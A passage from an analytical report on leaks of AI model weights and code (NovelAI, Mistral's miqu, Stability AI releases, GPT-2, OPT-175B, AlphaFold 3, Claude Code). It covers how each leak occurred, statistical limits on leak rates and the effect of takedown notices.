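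The evidence for an intrusion is the company's own statement, which is credible but gives little detail. A company might prefer to blame a hacker rather than an employee, but admitting to a hack three days after a major launch was also embarrassing, and no one has produced evidence of another explanation.

### The quarrel over AUTOMATIC1111

A developer using the pseudonym AUTOMATIC1111 made a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion through a web browser. Soon after the break-in, the program could also run NovelAI's leaked model. Stability AI then banned the developer from its Discord server, where much of the Stable Diffusion community talked.

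Mostaque explained the ban in the question-and-answer session. He praised the program for making Stable Diffusion accessible to many more people, but said Stability AI had a strict policy against supporting stolen code or leaked models, partly because users could face legal liability. He had looked at public and private messages, and took responsibility for the decision. He complained of insults, and said the developer could appeal but had not. Stability AI did not try to have the program removed from GitHub.

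NovelAI and AUTOMATIC1111 were each accused of copying the other's code. The person questioning Mostaque asked why NovelAI had used AUTOMATIC1111's code. Mostaque replied that NovelAI had acknowledged copying some code covered by the AGPL, an open-source licence, and had withdrawn it and apologised as soon as someone pointed this out. He added that this "did not happen in this case", meaning that AUTOMATIC1111 had not done the same with the code allegedly taken from NovelAI.

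Earlier in the same answer, however, Mostaque had said that AUTOMATIC1111's program was "not open source". Code under the AGPL is open source by definition, so either he was wrong about one of the licences or NovelAI copied the code from somewhere else.

AUTOMATIC1111 evidently did not accept the accusation, and some users took the developer's side. In the *Legal issue(s)* thread about Stable Diffusion 1.5, one commenter called the "AUTOMATIC1111 drama" another example of Stability AI's poor judgement and suggested that the company had spread falsehoods. The comment shows that the ban was unpopular, but it is not evidence about the code.

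The program's ability to run the leaked model does not prove that its developer copied anything from NovelAI. Reading CLIP's second-to-last layer requires only a small change to ordinary Stable Diffusion software. A programmer can also work out much of a hypernetwork's structure from its file, which records the name and size of each block of numbers. Identical code would be better evidence of copying, but it could also have come from the public Stable Diffusion code, which both programs built on.

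Settling the question would require a line-by-line comparison, which Mostaque did not present. Anlatan was more specific in its November complaint about the other GitHub user, identifying the folder that contained its copied code.

Mostaque was also not neutral. He said that Stability AI and NovelAI had no commercial partnership and did not pay each other, but he described NovelAI as a collaborator whose engineers had helped with Stability AI's code. In the same session, he complained that US congresswoman Anna Eshoo was calling for restrictions on Stability AI's technology, so he had a political reason to distance himself from anything stolen.

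In his answer, he also acknowledged the August leak, which Stability AI had left out of its release post. "So our model weights, when we released it for academia, were leaked," he said, without suggesting who was responsible.

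## How did a customer's employee come to publish a Mistral model?

Mistral AI gave some customers the weights of an unreleased language model to run themselves, whereas NovelAI did not share its weights. According to Mistral, an employee of one of those customers leaked the model, which became known as miqu. This is the only leak covered here that the developer has publicly blamed on someone who was allowed to have the file. Mistral has not publicly named the employee or the customer.

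### The upload and the confirmation

On about 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded the model to Hugging Face as "miqu-1-70b". The technology news site VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link that day on 4chan, where people who run language models on their own computers had a regular discussion thread. Word spread from there to X.

In the original 491-byte description, *miqu 70b*, miqudev called the upload the "first model in the potential series", gave Mistral's prompt format and told users not to change the settings that let the model handle 32,000 tokens at once. Miqudev also reported testing only one combination of output settings, but did not say who had trained the model or where the files came from.

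Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X on 31 January, in a post that TechBriefly reproduced in part. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of "an old model" that Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly". Mistral had wanted to start working quickly with "a few selected customers", he wrote, so it had retrained the model from Llama 2, a language model whose weights Meta had published, as soon as it could use its whole computing cluster. He added that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, and that the company had made good progress since.

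Mistral 7B came out on 27 September 2023, so the leaked model had finished pretraining four months earlier.

Mensch also proposed an edit to miqudev's Hugging Face page with the comment "Might consider attribution", a joke that makes sense only if the model was Mistral's.

Some users had suspected Mistral of leaking the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In December, the company had released Mixtral, its strongest open model, through a torrent link that it didn't explain at first, but it did so under its own name. Mistral was also trying to win over large businesses, and it had little to gain from telling them that a customer's employee had leaked its model, or that the model was built on one of Meta's. Mensch's account is therefore more believable than the theory that Mistral leaked the model for publicity, although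 he did not explain how the company had identified the source.

### Why the customer had the files

Before Mistral had any model weights, it planned to give them to customers. Smith and Lewin reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (June 2023) that they had seen the memo its founders had shown investors. A copy later appeared online as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024), and its main promises match The Decoder's account of the memo.

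In the memo, the founders criticised OpenAI and its competitors for offering only hosted access, which forced businesses to send valuable data to a model they could not inspect, perhaps in another legal jurisdiction. They said Mistral's customers would always have access to the architecture and trained weights, even if the model was not open to the public. Customers could run the model on a private cloud and feed their data into different parts of it instead of converting it all to text first.

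The founders also planned to find their first customers by exploring the needs of large industrial companies with outside integrators, firms that build new software into a client's existing systems. The integrators would receive "full access to our best (non-open source) model". Mensch's "early access customer" could therefore have been an integrator, not the company that planned to use the model. If Mistral followed this plan, a project with a single client could also have given two companies the files.

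Mistral repeated the offer publicly on the day the leaked model finished pretraining. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), it announced commercial models that customers could run on their own machines or in private cloud space, "distributed as white-box solutions" with weights and source code included. The company was still working on hosted access. When its hosted platform launched in December, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it had a waiting list.

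So delivering files was probably the quickest way to serve a customer in autumn 2023. Mistral could instead have run the model on a private server for a handful of customers, but they would have had to send their data to a company only a few months old.

In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, an interview by the investor Elad Gil, Mensch said that many large companies can't easily use an outside hosted service because they must first put it through procurement and a risk assessment. He said Mistral had started with financial services, the industry he considered readiest to adopt the technology. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the customer whose employee published the model was a bank or an insurer, but this is only a guess.

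The rush also explains the use of Llama 2. Mensch told Gil that Mistral had started with no GPUs (the chips used for training) and had trained Mistral 7B on about 500. According to the memo, the founders planned to build up gradually over the summer and rent 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September 2023. This fits Mensch's statement that work on the larger model began when the whole cluster became available. Meta had published Llama 2 in July, including a version with about 70 billion weights, ten times as many as Mistral 7B. By training those weights further, Mistral could offer a large model without paying for all of its training.

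### What the customer had agreed to

Neither Mistral nor the customer has published their contract, so its terms can only be inferred. In the memo, the founders wrote of "licensing full access to the models (including the trained weights)", which suggests that customers would be allowed to use the weights but would not own them. A few months after the leak, Mensch told Gil that Mistral shipped weights to some customers and let them modify the model and train it further. Neither remark covers secure storage, how many staff could have access or the deletion of old copies.

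Mensch's word "leaked" implies that the employee had no permission to publish the model. His phrase "distributed quite openly" is less clear. He can't have meant that anyone could download the model, because then there would have been nothing to leak. He may have meant that Mistral put few restrictions on how customers shared the files internally, or he may have been playing down the loss. The watermark suggests that Mistral took at least one precaution, because a watermark can help show which customer a copy came from.

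If "a few selected customers" is accurate, far fewer companies had this model than there were researchers with access to Stable Diffusion. However, each company may have given the files to many people, and the company, not Mistral, would normally have chosen which employees could open them.

### What the file sizes show

The repository, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, contained three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Each was a complete copy of the model, quantised to a different degree. PromptLayer's *miqu-1-70b*, a summary of the model, lists 69 billion weights, so each copy's compression can be calculated from its file size.

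The smallest file is 25.5 billion bytes, or 204 billion bits, which is about 3.0 bits for each of the model's 69 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model would take up 138 GB.

| Copy | Size | Bits per weight | Share of the 16-bit size | Download at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled 2-bit | 25.5 GB | 3.0 | 18% | 34 minutes |
| Labelled 4-bit | 41.4 GB | 4.8 | 30% | 55 minutes |
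| Labelled 5-bit | 48.8 GB | 5.7 | 35% | 65 minutes |
| 16-bit (not in the upload) | 138 GB | 16 | 100% | about 3 hours |

The averages are higher than the labels partly because of the block scales, and partly because this type of quantisation uses extra bits for some of the parts where errors do the most damage.

These figures confirm Mensch's statement that the copy was quantised, but they don't show who quantised it. Mistral may have delivered a compressed version so that the customer could run it on cheaper hardware. The employee, or someone who got the files from the employee, may also have compressed them before the upload. All three files are in GGUF, a format used by llama.cpp, a free program popular with people who run models at home. Hobbyists often publish several sizes to suit different computers, so someone probably prepared at least some of the files for public release.

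Miqudev didn't release a 16-bit version, and may have chosen not to share it or may never have had it. Someone with that version could make all three smaller files, but someone with only the 5-bit file could also make the other two from it, with some further loss of accuracy.

### How outsiders guessed the origin

For three days, people had to work out the model's origin from its files and answers. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a newsletter that summarises online discussions about AI, recorded three theories from 27 and 28 January. The model might be a leaked copy of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its hosted platform. It might instead be a distillation, trained to imitate Mistral Medium's answers, or a version of Llama 2 that someone had trained further. The newsletter concluded that neither a leak nor a distillation had been proven.

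The prompt format was one clue that miqu came from Mistral. Developers train a chat model with particular markers around each user message, and miqu used Mistral's. But the chat version of Llama 2 has nearly the same markers, and anyone can train a model to use them.

The name "miqu" was another clue. VentureBeat quoted Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, who wondered whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". The software company Second State explained the name the same way. This was probably right, since the model turned out to be a quantized Mistral model, but someone trying to pass off an ordinary model as a leak could have picked the same name.

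The model's behaviour seemed to be better evidence. Some people thought it answered much like Mistral Medium, though less well on difficult tasks. One tester reported that it scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and asked whether the leak was "legit". But similar answers could not rule out distillation, because a different model trained on Mistral Medium's outputs would also give them.

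Examining the weights didn't immediately help. AI News linked to posts by a user who had analysed what seems to have been the same model. The user first announced that it had the same architecture as Mixtral, but later called this a false alarm and suggested that someone had assembled the model from duplicated layers.

Mensch's statement showed that two of the theories were partly right. The model had leaked from Mistral, and Mistral had made it from Llama 2.

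### Testing the link to Llama 2

A year later, researchers at Stanford University independently checked the Llama 2 part of Mensch's statement. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models began training from separate sets of random weights.

Many of a language model's layers contain thousands of "hidden units", each with its own row of weights. The test relies on the fact that shuffling the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. A unit's position is therefore arbitrary, set by the random weights that training started from. Further training changes the units gradually but normally leaves them in the same positions.

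In simplified form, the test works like this:

1. Take the same layer from both models, and compare every unit in one with every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the rows of weights in each pair are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check whether units tend to be paired with those in the same position: the first with the first, the second with the second and so on.
4. Calculate how likely such a good match would be if the two models had started separately, and combine the results from all the layers.

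If ten units are paired at random, the chance that every unit lands in its own position is 1 in 3,628,800. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 of the relevant layers, each with 28,672 units, so even a partial match across the model would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

For miqu and Llama 2, the probability was below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's standard number format. Zhu and colleagues used the same test to compare Llama 2 with two other models that share its architecture, Llama 3.1 and the finance model Palmyra-Fin, and got probabilities of 0.57 and 0.54, which are unremarkable for unrelated models.

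Tests on smaller models give good reason to trust this result. Among 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama, the method identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data in the same way but from different random starting weights, and the method correctly classified them as unrelated. Similar training data therefore can't explain the match between miqu and Llama 2.

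The test doesn't show which of two models came first, but Meta published Llama 2 months before miqu appeared. Together with the match, this confirms that miqu descends from Llama 2 and rules out an entirely new model trained to imitate Mistral Medium. But an amateur's modified version of Llama 2 would also have matched, even one trained on Mistral Medium's answers. The main evidence that Mistral did the training is still Mensch's statement. He was in a position to know, and had little reason to claim a Llama 2 derivative that wasn't his company's.

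### Was miqu an early Mistral Medium?

After Mensch's post, AI News ran the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", but Mensch had only described an old model for early customers and had not mentioned Mistral Medium. Miqu would be a checkpoint of Mistral Medium only if Mistral had continued training the same weights until they became the model it sold in December.

Mistral plausibly improved miqu to make a model it offered on its hosted platform. It had about ten weeks between the end of miqu's pretraining and the platform's launch, which was enough time to improve an existing model. The two models also had similar test scores and ways of answering, and a small company would have had good reason to keep building on the best large model it had.

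But the same similarities could arise between two models that one team trained separately, especially if it used much of the same data to teach both to follow instructions. Mistral also wrote on 27 September that it was already training "much larger models" and moving towards "novel architectures". The larger models may have included miqu, which finished pretraining that day. The new architectures included Mixtral's, which divides the work among several smaller networks called experts. Mistral may have built Mistral Medium in a similar way.

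Miqu was probably a forerunner of Mistral Medium in that it did a similar job for Mistral's first customers. Whether Mistral Medium was made from the same weights is unconfirmed. The test used by Zhu and colleagues could help to settle this, but it requires the weights of both models, and Mistral kept those of the original Mistral Medium closed.

### How good the model was in 2024

Miqu attracted attention because it performed unusually well for a model that people could run at home. One user tested the 4-bit file on EQ-Bench, which measures how well a model understands emotions in dialogue. It scored 83.5, higher than Mistral Medium and every other model on the list except GPT-4, then the strongest available.

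Other results were less impressive. TechBriefly described a test based on German data protection exams in which miqu answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions correctly, while GPT-4 and Mixtral answered all 18 correctly. Miqu also failed to follow an instruction to reply only with "OK" when given information. In the discussions that AI News summarised, some users called the model excellent, while others had expected more. These users were running different files of the model, and they generally agreed that files with more bits per weight gave better answers.

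The most complete set of scores comes from the user 152334H, who converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits to make a copy called *miqu-1-70b-sf*. This copy averaged 76.6 across six tests on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, including 75.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 67.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When 152334H tested the same weights independently, they scored 74.0% on MMLU and 70.4% on GSM8K. Since the test setup alone can change scores by two or three points, the narrow gaps between miqu and Mistral Medium are poor evidence about whether they were the same model.

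It is impossible to tell from these scores exactly how good the customer's version was. Converting a quantised file back to 16 bits makes it larger but does not restore the lost accuracy, and nobody has publicly released the original for comparison.

### What Mistral did not disclose

Mensch's post left out most of what another company would need to learn from the leak. He did not say how many customers had the model or how many people at each could copy it. He also did not say whether Mistral identified the source through the watermark, a confession or some other means. He mentioned no penalty, and it is not publicly known whether the employee lost their job, or whether Mistral ended the customer's access or asked for compensation.

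It is also unclear whether the employee was miqudev. Mensch wrote that the employee "leaked" the model, which could mean uploading it or giving it to someone who did. He called the employee "over-enthusiastic", which suggests he saw no malice or attempt to make money, but the employee has never publicly given a reason.

Neither Mistral nor the customer seems to have said anything important about the leak since. Mistral kept delivering weights to customers. Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was a closed model that customers could run themselves on four or more GPUs. In 2026, The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers 'immense leverage'* reported that Mistral was still deploying models on customers' own infrastructure as well as through hosted services.

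## Which channel produced each leak, and how often do such channels leak?

Miqu is the only one of the four leaks that can be tied to a distribution channel with much confidence. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 leaked while researchers could download them, but nobody has shown that a researcher was responsible. NovelAI never gave its weights to customers. The leak rate for gated releases and customer deliveries can't be estimated from these cases, because nobody knows how many of either there have been or how many leaks stayed private.

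| Case | Intended channel | Who lawfully held the weights | Terms | Route out | Evidence for the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Gated release, shortly before an open one | Developers, partners, hosts and approved researchers | Research only; no passing on | Posted on 4chan, probably by or through a researcher | Weak: inferred from timing and from who had access |
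| NovelAI, October 2022 | Hosted access | The company and any suppliers storing its files | Subscribers had no right to the weights | Intrusion | Moderate: the company's own statements, with little detail |
| SDXL 0.9, summer 2023 | Gated release, shortly before an open one | Stability AI, its host, approved researchers and some testers | Non-commercial research; no passing on | Torrent from an unknown source | Weak: inferred from who had access |
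| Miqu, January 2024 | Delivery to customers | Mistral and a few early-access customers | Unpublished contract | A customer's employee | Fairly strong: the developer's word, without independent confirmation |

### How secure each classification is

The claim that miqu came from a customer's lawful copy depends on a single post by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, which VentureBeat treated as confirmation. The statistical match with Llama 2 supports Mensch's account of the model's origin, but it can't show how the files left Mistral's control.

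His account was also convenient for Mistral, because a company that sells to large businesses would probably rather blame a customer's employee than admit to a break-in or a disloyal employee of its own. But a false account would have been risky, because Mistral had only a few early-access customers and any of them could have contradicted it. None is known to have done so.

Stable Diffusion leaked during a gated release. The most likely source is an approved researcher, but staff, partners and hosts also had copies.

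The evidence that a researcher leaked the model is weaker for SDXL 0.9. Civitai, a website where people share image models, noted that "a number of testers and community creators" also had early access, so the source could have been someone who never applied for academic access. Civitai later crossed out this note and wrote that Stability AI seemed to have quietly let everyone download version 0.9. The company had probably stopped vetting applicants, but it still required them to accept the research licence.

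That licence also makes it harder to count the people who had the file. Stability AI let applicants accept the licence on behalf of an employer or another organisation, so one approval could have covered several people.

It is more certain that NovelAI's leak did not come through a distribution channel than that an outsider broke in. Customers had no copy of the weights to leak, and that would be true even if the culprit turned out to be an employee misusing an approved account.

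### Would hosted access have prevented the leaks?

One way to test a channel's role in a leak is to ask whether the leak would have happened if outsiders had received only hosted access.

If Mistral had offered only hosted access, Miqu almost certainly would not have leaked in the same way. The employee could have shared a password or copied the model's answers, but would have had no weights to upload. However, Mistral had promised customers that they could run models themselves, so it might have lost some of them.

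The source of the Stable Diffusion leak is unknown. Hosted access would have prevented the leak if a researcher was responsible, but would have made no difference if the source was a member of staff, a partner or a host.

Solaiman counts 12 days between the first hosted release of Stable Diffusion and the leak, and cites the case as a reason to guard against leaks in staged releases. But the weights did not leak through the hosted version, and preventing the leak would have achieved little because they were due to become public within days.

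Similarly, hosted access to SDXL 0.9 would have stopped leaks by researchers and by any testers who had downloaded the files, but not leaks by Stability AI's own staff.

NovelAI's weights leaked even though its customers had only hosted access. Hosted access removes outside recipients as a source of leaks, but the developer still has to protect its own systems and those of its suppliers.

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows the risk of giving many outsiders hosted access to a model that others badly want. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

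The group that got in is not known to have obtained any weights. If Anthropic had delivered the weights to all 40 companies, a similar lapse could have given the group a permanent copy.

Hosted access would have prevented the miqu leak and probably both Stability AI leaks, but it did not prevent NovelAI's. These cases don't show how often the other channels fail.

### Restricted releases without a known leak

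A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of releases that could have leaked. For these channels, those releases are every gated release and every delivery of weights to a customer, including the uneventful ones that nobody wrote about.

Of three well-known restricted releases (GPT-2 in 2019, OPT-175B in 2022 and AlphaFold 3), only GPT-2 was clearly uneventful.

OpenAI announced the text generator **GPT-2** in February 2019 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, until November because it feared misuse such as fake news. In the meantime, it arranged for four research organisations to study the model: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute.

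It is unclear how many of the four partners received the weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI provided the model under a legal agreement "and/or" gave partners a secure interface for generating text with it. The Texas researchers may well have had the files, because they were studying text from versions of the model trained further on specialised data, but OpenAI could have done that training for them.

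OpenAI's agreement with its partners was stricter than Stability AI's research licences. Partners could use the model only for purposes listed in their contract and could not give it to third parties. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

In an August 2019 update, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of that size. The company therefore knew of no leak in the first six months, and none is known from the remaining three. The file was about 3 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is small enough to share easily, so its size doesn't explain why it stayed private.

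**OPT-175B** was a language model with 175 billion weights, which Meta offered on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). The same paper announced smaller versions, with up to 66 billion weights, that anyone could download.

A public page on Hugging Face offers a converted copy of the full OPT-175B model, uploaded before October 2023 according to its file list. The uploader attached a licence file but did not mention whether Meta had agreed. Either the model leaked and hardly anyone noticed, or Meta allowed the copy. OPT-175B therefore cannot count as a model whose weights are known to have stayed with approved applicants.

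**AlphaFold 3** predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind's request form limits the model's weights to non-commercial organisations. Applicants must give their organisation's name and website address, and Google decides whether to approve them. Approved applicants may share the weights within their organisation but not outside it, and each file contains an identifier linked to the application. In June 2026, Google DeepMind still told users that they could use the weights only if they had received them directly from Google.

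By September 2026, a public page for a browser-based structure predictor was offering what its owner described as a 265 MB compressed export of AlphaFold 3's weights. The owner warns visitors that downloading the files means accepting DeepMind's terms. Google's stated rule would bar visitors from using a copy they got from someone else, unless Google had made an exception. It may have, and the owner is open about where the weights came from, so we would need to know more before calling this a leak.

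Two of the three releases that seemed not to have leaked turned out to have public copies of uncertain status. A list of releases with "no known leak" may include many that nobody has checked.

### What a run of 20 releases without a leak would show

If a careful search found 20 restricted releases and no leaks, that would be encouraging, but the true leak rate could still be fairly high.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial finds no cases of a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give an exact formula for the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result. Applied to leaks, it works like this:

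1. Assume that every release has the same chance *p* of leaking and that the releases are independent. The chance that one release does not leak is 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that none of *n* releases leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. For 95% confidence, find the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%. Any higher leak rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.
4. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

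With 20 releases, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861, so the upper limit is 13.9%. If one in seven such releases leaked on average, there would be no leaks in a set of 20 nearly 5% of the time, and if one in ten leaked, about 12% of the time.

| Independent releases, none of which leaked | Upper limit for the leak rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

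GPT-2 on its own belongs in the top row, which rules out almost no leak rates. Even if all four partners had the weights and each counts as a separate delivery, the upper limit on the leak rate only falls to 53%. To show that fewer than 1% of such deliveries leak, a developer would need about 300 of them without a leak.

A simpler version of the calculation, the rule of three, divides three by the number of cases. For 20 releases it gives 15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

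The assumptions in the first step are generous. Releases differ in their chance of leaking, partly because some have many more recipients than others, so an average leak rate across small and large releases would be a poor estimate for either.

Releases may also not be independent of each other. Stability AI's two gated releases attracted many of the same enthusiasts, so the second leak adds less new evidence than the first. If 20 releases with no known leak all went to the same few trusted universities, they would also provide less evidence than 20 releases to unrelated groups.

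The chance of a leak also depends on how long recipients hold the weights. OpenAI's partners had to keep GPT-2 private for at most nine months, after which anyone could download it. A researcher who receives AlphaFold 3 may have the file for years. Leaks per recipient per year is therefore a better measure than leaks per release, but developers rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

### Why the known leaks can't supply a rate

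Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and miqu are in the table because they leaked, so their 100% leak rate doesn't show how often gated releases and customer deliveries leak in general. Three leaks would be half of the total if there had been six such releases and deliveries, but only 1% if there had been 300.

To estimate a leak rate, someone would have to list the restricted releases from a given period before checking which leaked, then search equally hard for copies of each one. This might be feasible for gated models on Hugging Face, whose pages are public. But many of those gates automatically approve anyone who accepts the terms. Including these models would make the rate look very low, because people have little reason to leak a file that anyone can get.

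Customer deliveries are even harder to count, since the contracts are usually confidential. Mistral, for example, has not published how many customers it has sent weights to. If outsiders hear only about the deliveries that leak, the leak rate will seem higher than it is.

Leaks that stay private have the opposite effect. Someone who posts a model on 4chan wants other people to have it, but a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would have reason to keep the leak secret. The developer may not find out either, because a customer's employee can copy a file on the customer's machines without leaving a trace on the developer's.

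Some developers also know about a breach long before the public does. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, determined in November 2025 that it had suffered what it called a "limited security incident". Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that Suno confirmed the hack to the news site 404 Media and said it mainly involved outdated code. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, dates from July 2026, eight months after Suno discovered the incident. There is no evidence that model weights leaked, but a company could keep a leak of weights quiet for just as long.

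The earlier limit of 13.9%, based on 20 releases with no publicly known leak, applies only to leaks that become public. Nobody knows what fraction of leaks do. If half become public, the limit for the true rate doubles to about 28%, and if only a quarter do, it rises to 56%.

*Missing data as data* illustrates the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare there. If only 10% answer and none reports a burglary, the evidence is much weaker. Most developers have never publicly said whether their restricted releases leaked, so the absence of reported leaks is similarly weak evidence that leaks are rare.

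### Did demand matter more than the channel?

Many people wanted each of the leaked models and could run it on hardware they already owned. This might explain the leaks better than how the developers distributed the files.

The releases that caused less trouble fit this explanation fairly well. At 16 bits per weight, OPT-175B takes 350 GB, far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. People who want something like AlphaFold 3 have alternatives, since one package of converted models includes seven published models with the same kind of architecture. GPT-2 had fewer substitutes at first, but by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced it. One group later published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

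Meta's LLaMA strengthens the case that demand matters. Meta offered the model to researchers through an application process much like OPT-175B's. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a 4chan user posted the whole package about a week after applications opened on 24 February 2023, and one person soon had a version with 13 billion weights running on a laptop.

The promise of an imminent open release is a less convincing explanation. It may well have made people more relaxed about sharing Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, but miqu leaked even though Mistral had made no such promise about it. In August 2019, OpenAI said it planned to release the full GPT-2 within a few months, and no partner is known to have leaked it before the release.

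Miqu also shows that a model can leak without much public demand for it. Mistral had not announced the model, so hardly anyone outside the company and its customers could have been asking for it. People were eager for strong models they could run at home, but it took only one enthusiastic employee to leak this one.

The GPT-2 case is harder to interpret. The model had attracted a lot of press attention and its file was small, both of which would have made a leak more likely. It may have stayed private because only a handful of organisations could have had it, because their contracts were strict, or by luck, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

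Demand and the channel probably both matter. Demand affects how strongly people want to obtain or share a model, while the channel determines how many of them have a file to share. A small group of recipients can still leak a little-known model, and a large group may keep one private if demand for it is low. With hosted access, outside users have no file to leak, but greater demand may lead someone to break into the developer's systems or borrow another person's login.

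Stable Diffusion offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. Beta testers of the hosted version used the same popular model as the researchers and could expect the same open release, but they had no weights file to leak.

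## What happened to the leaked weights, and could they be withdrawn?

No developer is known to have removed leaked weights from circulation. Stability AI released its first model publicly within days of the leak, Anlatan sent takedown notices, and Mistral left miqu online. Hobbyists built many new models from miqu, and probably some from NovelAI's weights.

### What each developer did

Stability AI's open release, which the company had planned before the leak, had the largest effect of the three. Once everyone could download the same checkpoints legally, withdrawing the leaked copies would have served no purpose.

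Anlatan tried to have copies removed. Under the DMCA, a copyright owner can complain to the website that hosts the material, which usually takes it down without waiting for a court order. The person who posted it can object with a counter-notice.

Anlatan named one repository and 23 forks (copies in other users' accounts) in its complaint to GitHub of 30 November 2022. It had to find and list each fork itself. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven had "ImageAI". The owner had probably renamed the original after most of the users copied it, so a search for the current name would have missed most of the forks.

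GitHub processed the complaint after giving at least some of the owners a chance to make changes. The pages probably came down, or their owners deleted the disputed parts. But Anlatan was objecting to download links and a folder of server code, and removing those would have made the weights harder to find without deleting the weights. Anlatan had also caught the same user once before, so whatever it did the first time had no lasting effect.

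In one of the two complaints to Google, as reposted in the thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, Anlatan noted that Google's form would not accept the address of a Colab notebook. Both complaints list a Google Drive address instead. It is not publicly known whether Google removed anything.

The Decoder reported that Mistral, by contrast, appeared to have no plans to remove miqu. Mensch jokingly proposed an edit to the model's description, "Might consider attribution". Ten months later, all three of miqudev's files were still on Hugging Face.

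Some users thought Hugging Face should act without waiting for Mistral. In a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, one person proposed removing miqu unless the uploader explained where it came from. They wanted to respect Mistral's contributions to open-source AI, and worried that the precedent would discourage other organisations from publishing models. Most people who replied disagreed. One promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another was already sharing it by torrent. A third asked Hugging Face to speak to Mistral first, since the company did not seem to mind.

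They were probably right that removal would have achieved little. By the time Mensch confirmed the leak on 31 January 2024, another user had already published a converted copy on a separate page.

### The Claude Code takedowns

A source code leak in 2026 shows how takedown notices work on a much larger scale. On 31 March, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a file of about 60 MB from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source code (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The company had apparently meant to upload only the finished version that computers run (Fortune, 2026). The leak covered about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, but no model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said there had been no security breach, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source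 code* (2026).

Copies spread across GitHub within hours. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub had promised not to disable a repository's forks automatically unless the complaint explicitly included them, so Anlatan had to list all 23. But if a repository and its forks number more than 100, and the complainant alleges that most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub may disable the whole group. It had already done this to 438 repositories after a complaint from Anthropic (2025) the previous March, and this time it disabled more than 8,100.

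Many of the repositories GitHub disabled were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). That was about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, and users could then recover the rest. The Star reported on 2 April that Anthropic had scaled the takedown back, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* mentioned only the removals.

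The figure of 8,100 almost certainly counts repositories, although some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe it as the number of separate takedown requests. According to Jenkins, GitHub received only 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025, and these affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

Even the corrected request covered only direct copies. The Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language overnight. Users bookmarked this version, Claw-Code, about 100,000 times, and it was still online at the end of April. Anthropic might argue that Claw-Code is an adaptation of its work. Jenkins considers that argument legally untested, partly because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and an American appeals court appears to have ruled out copyright for works made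 entirely by AI.

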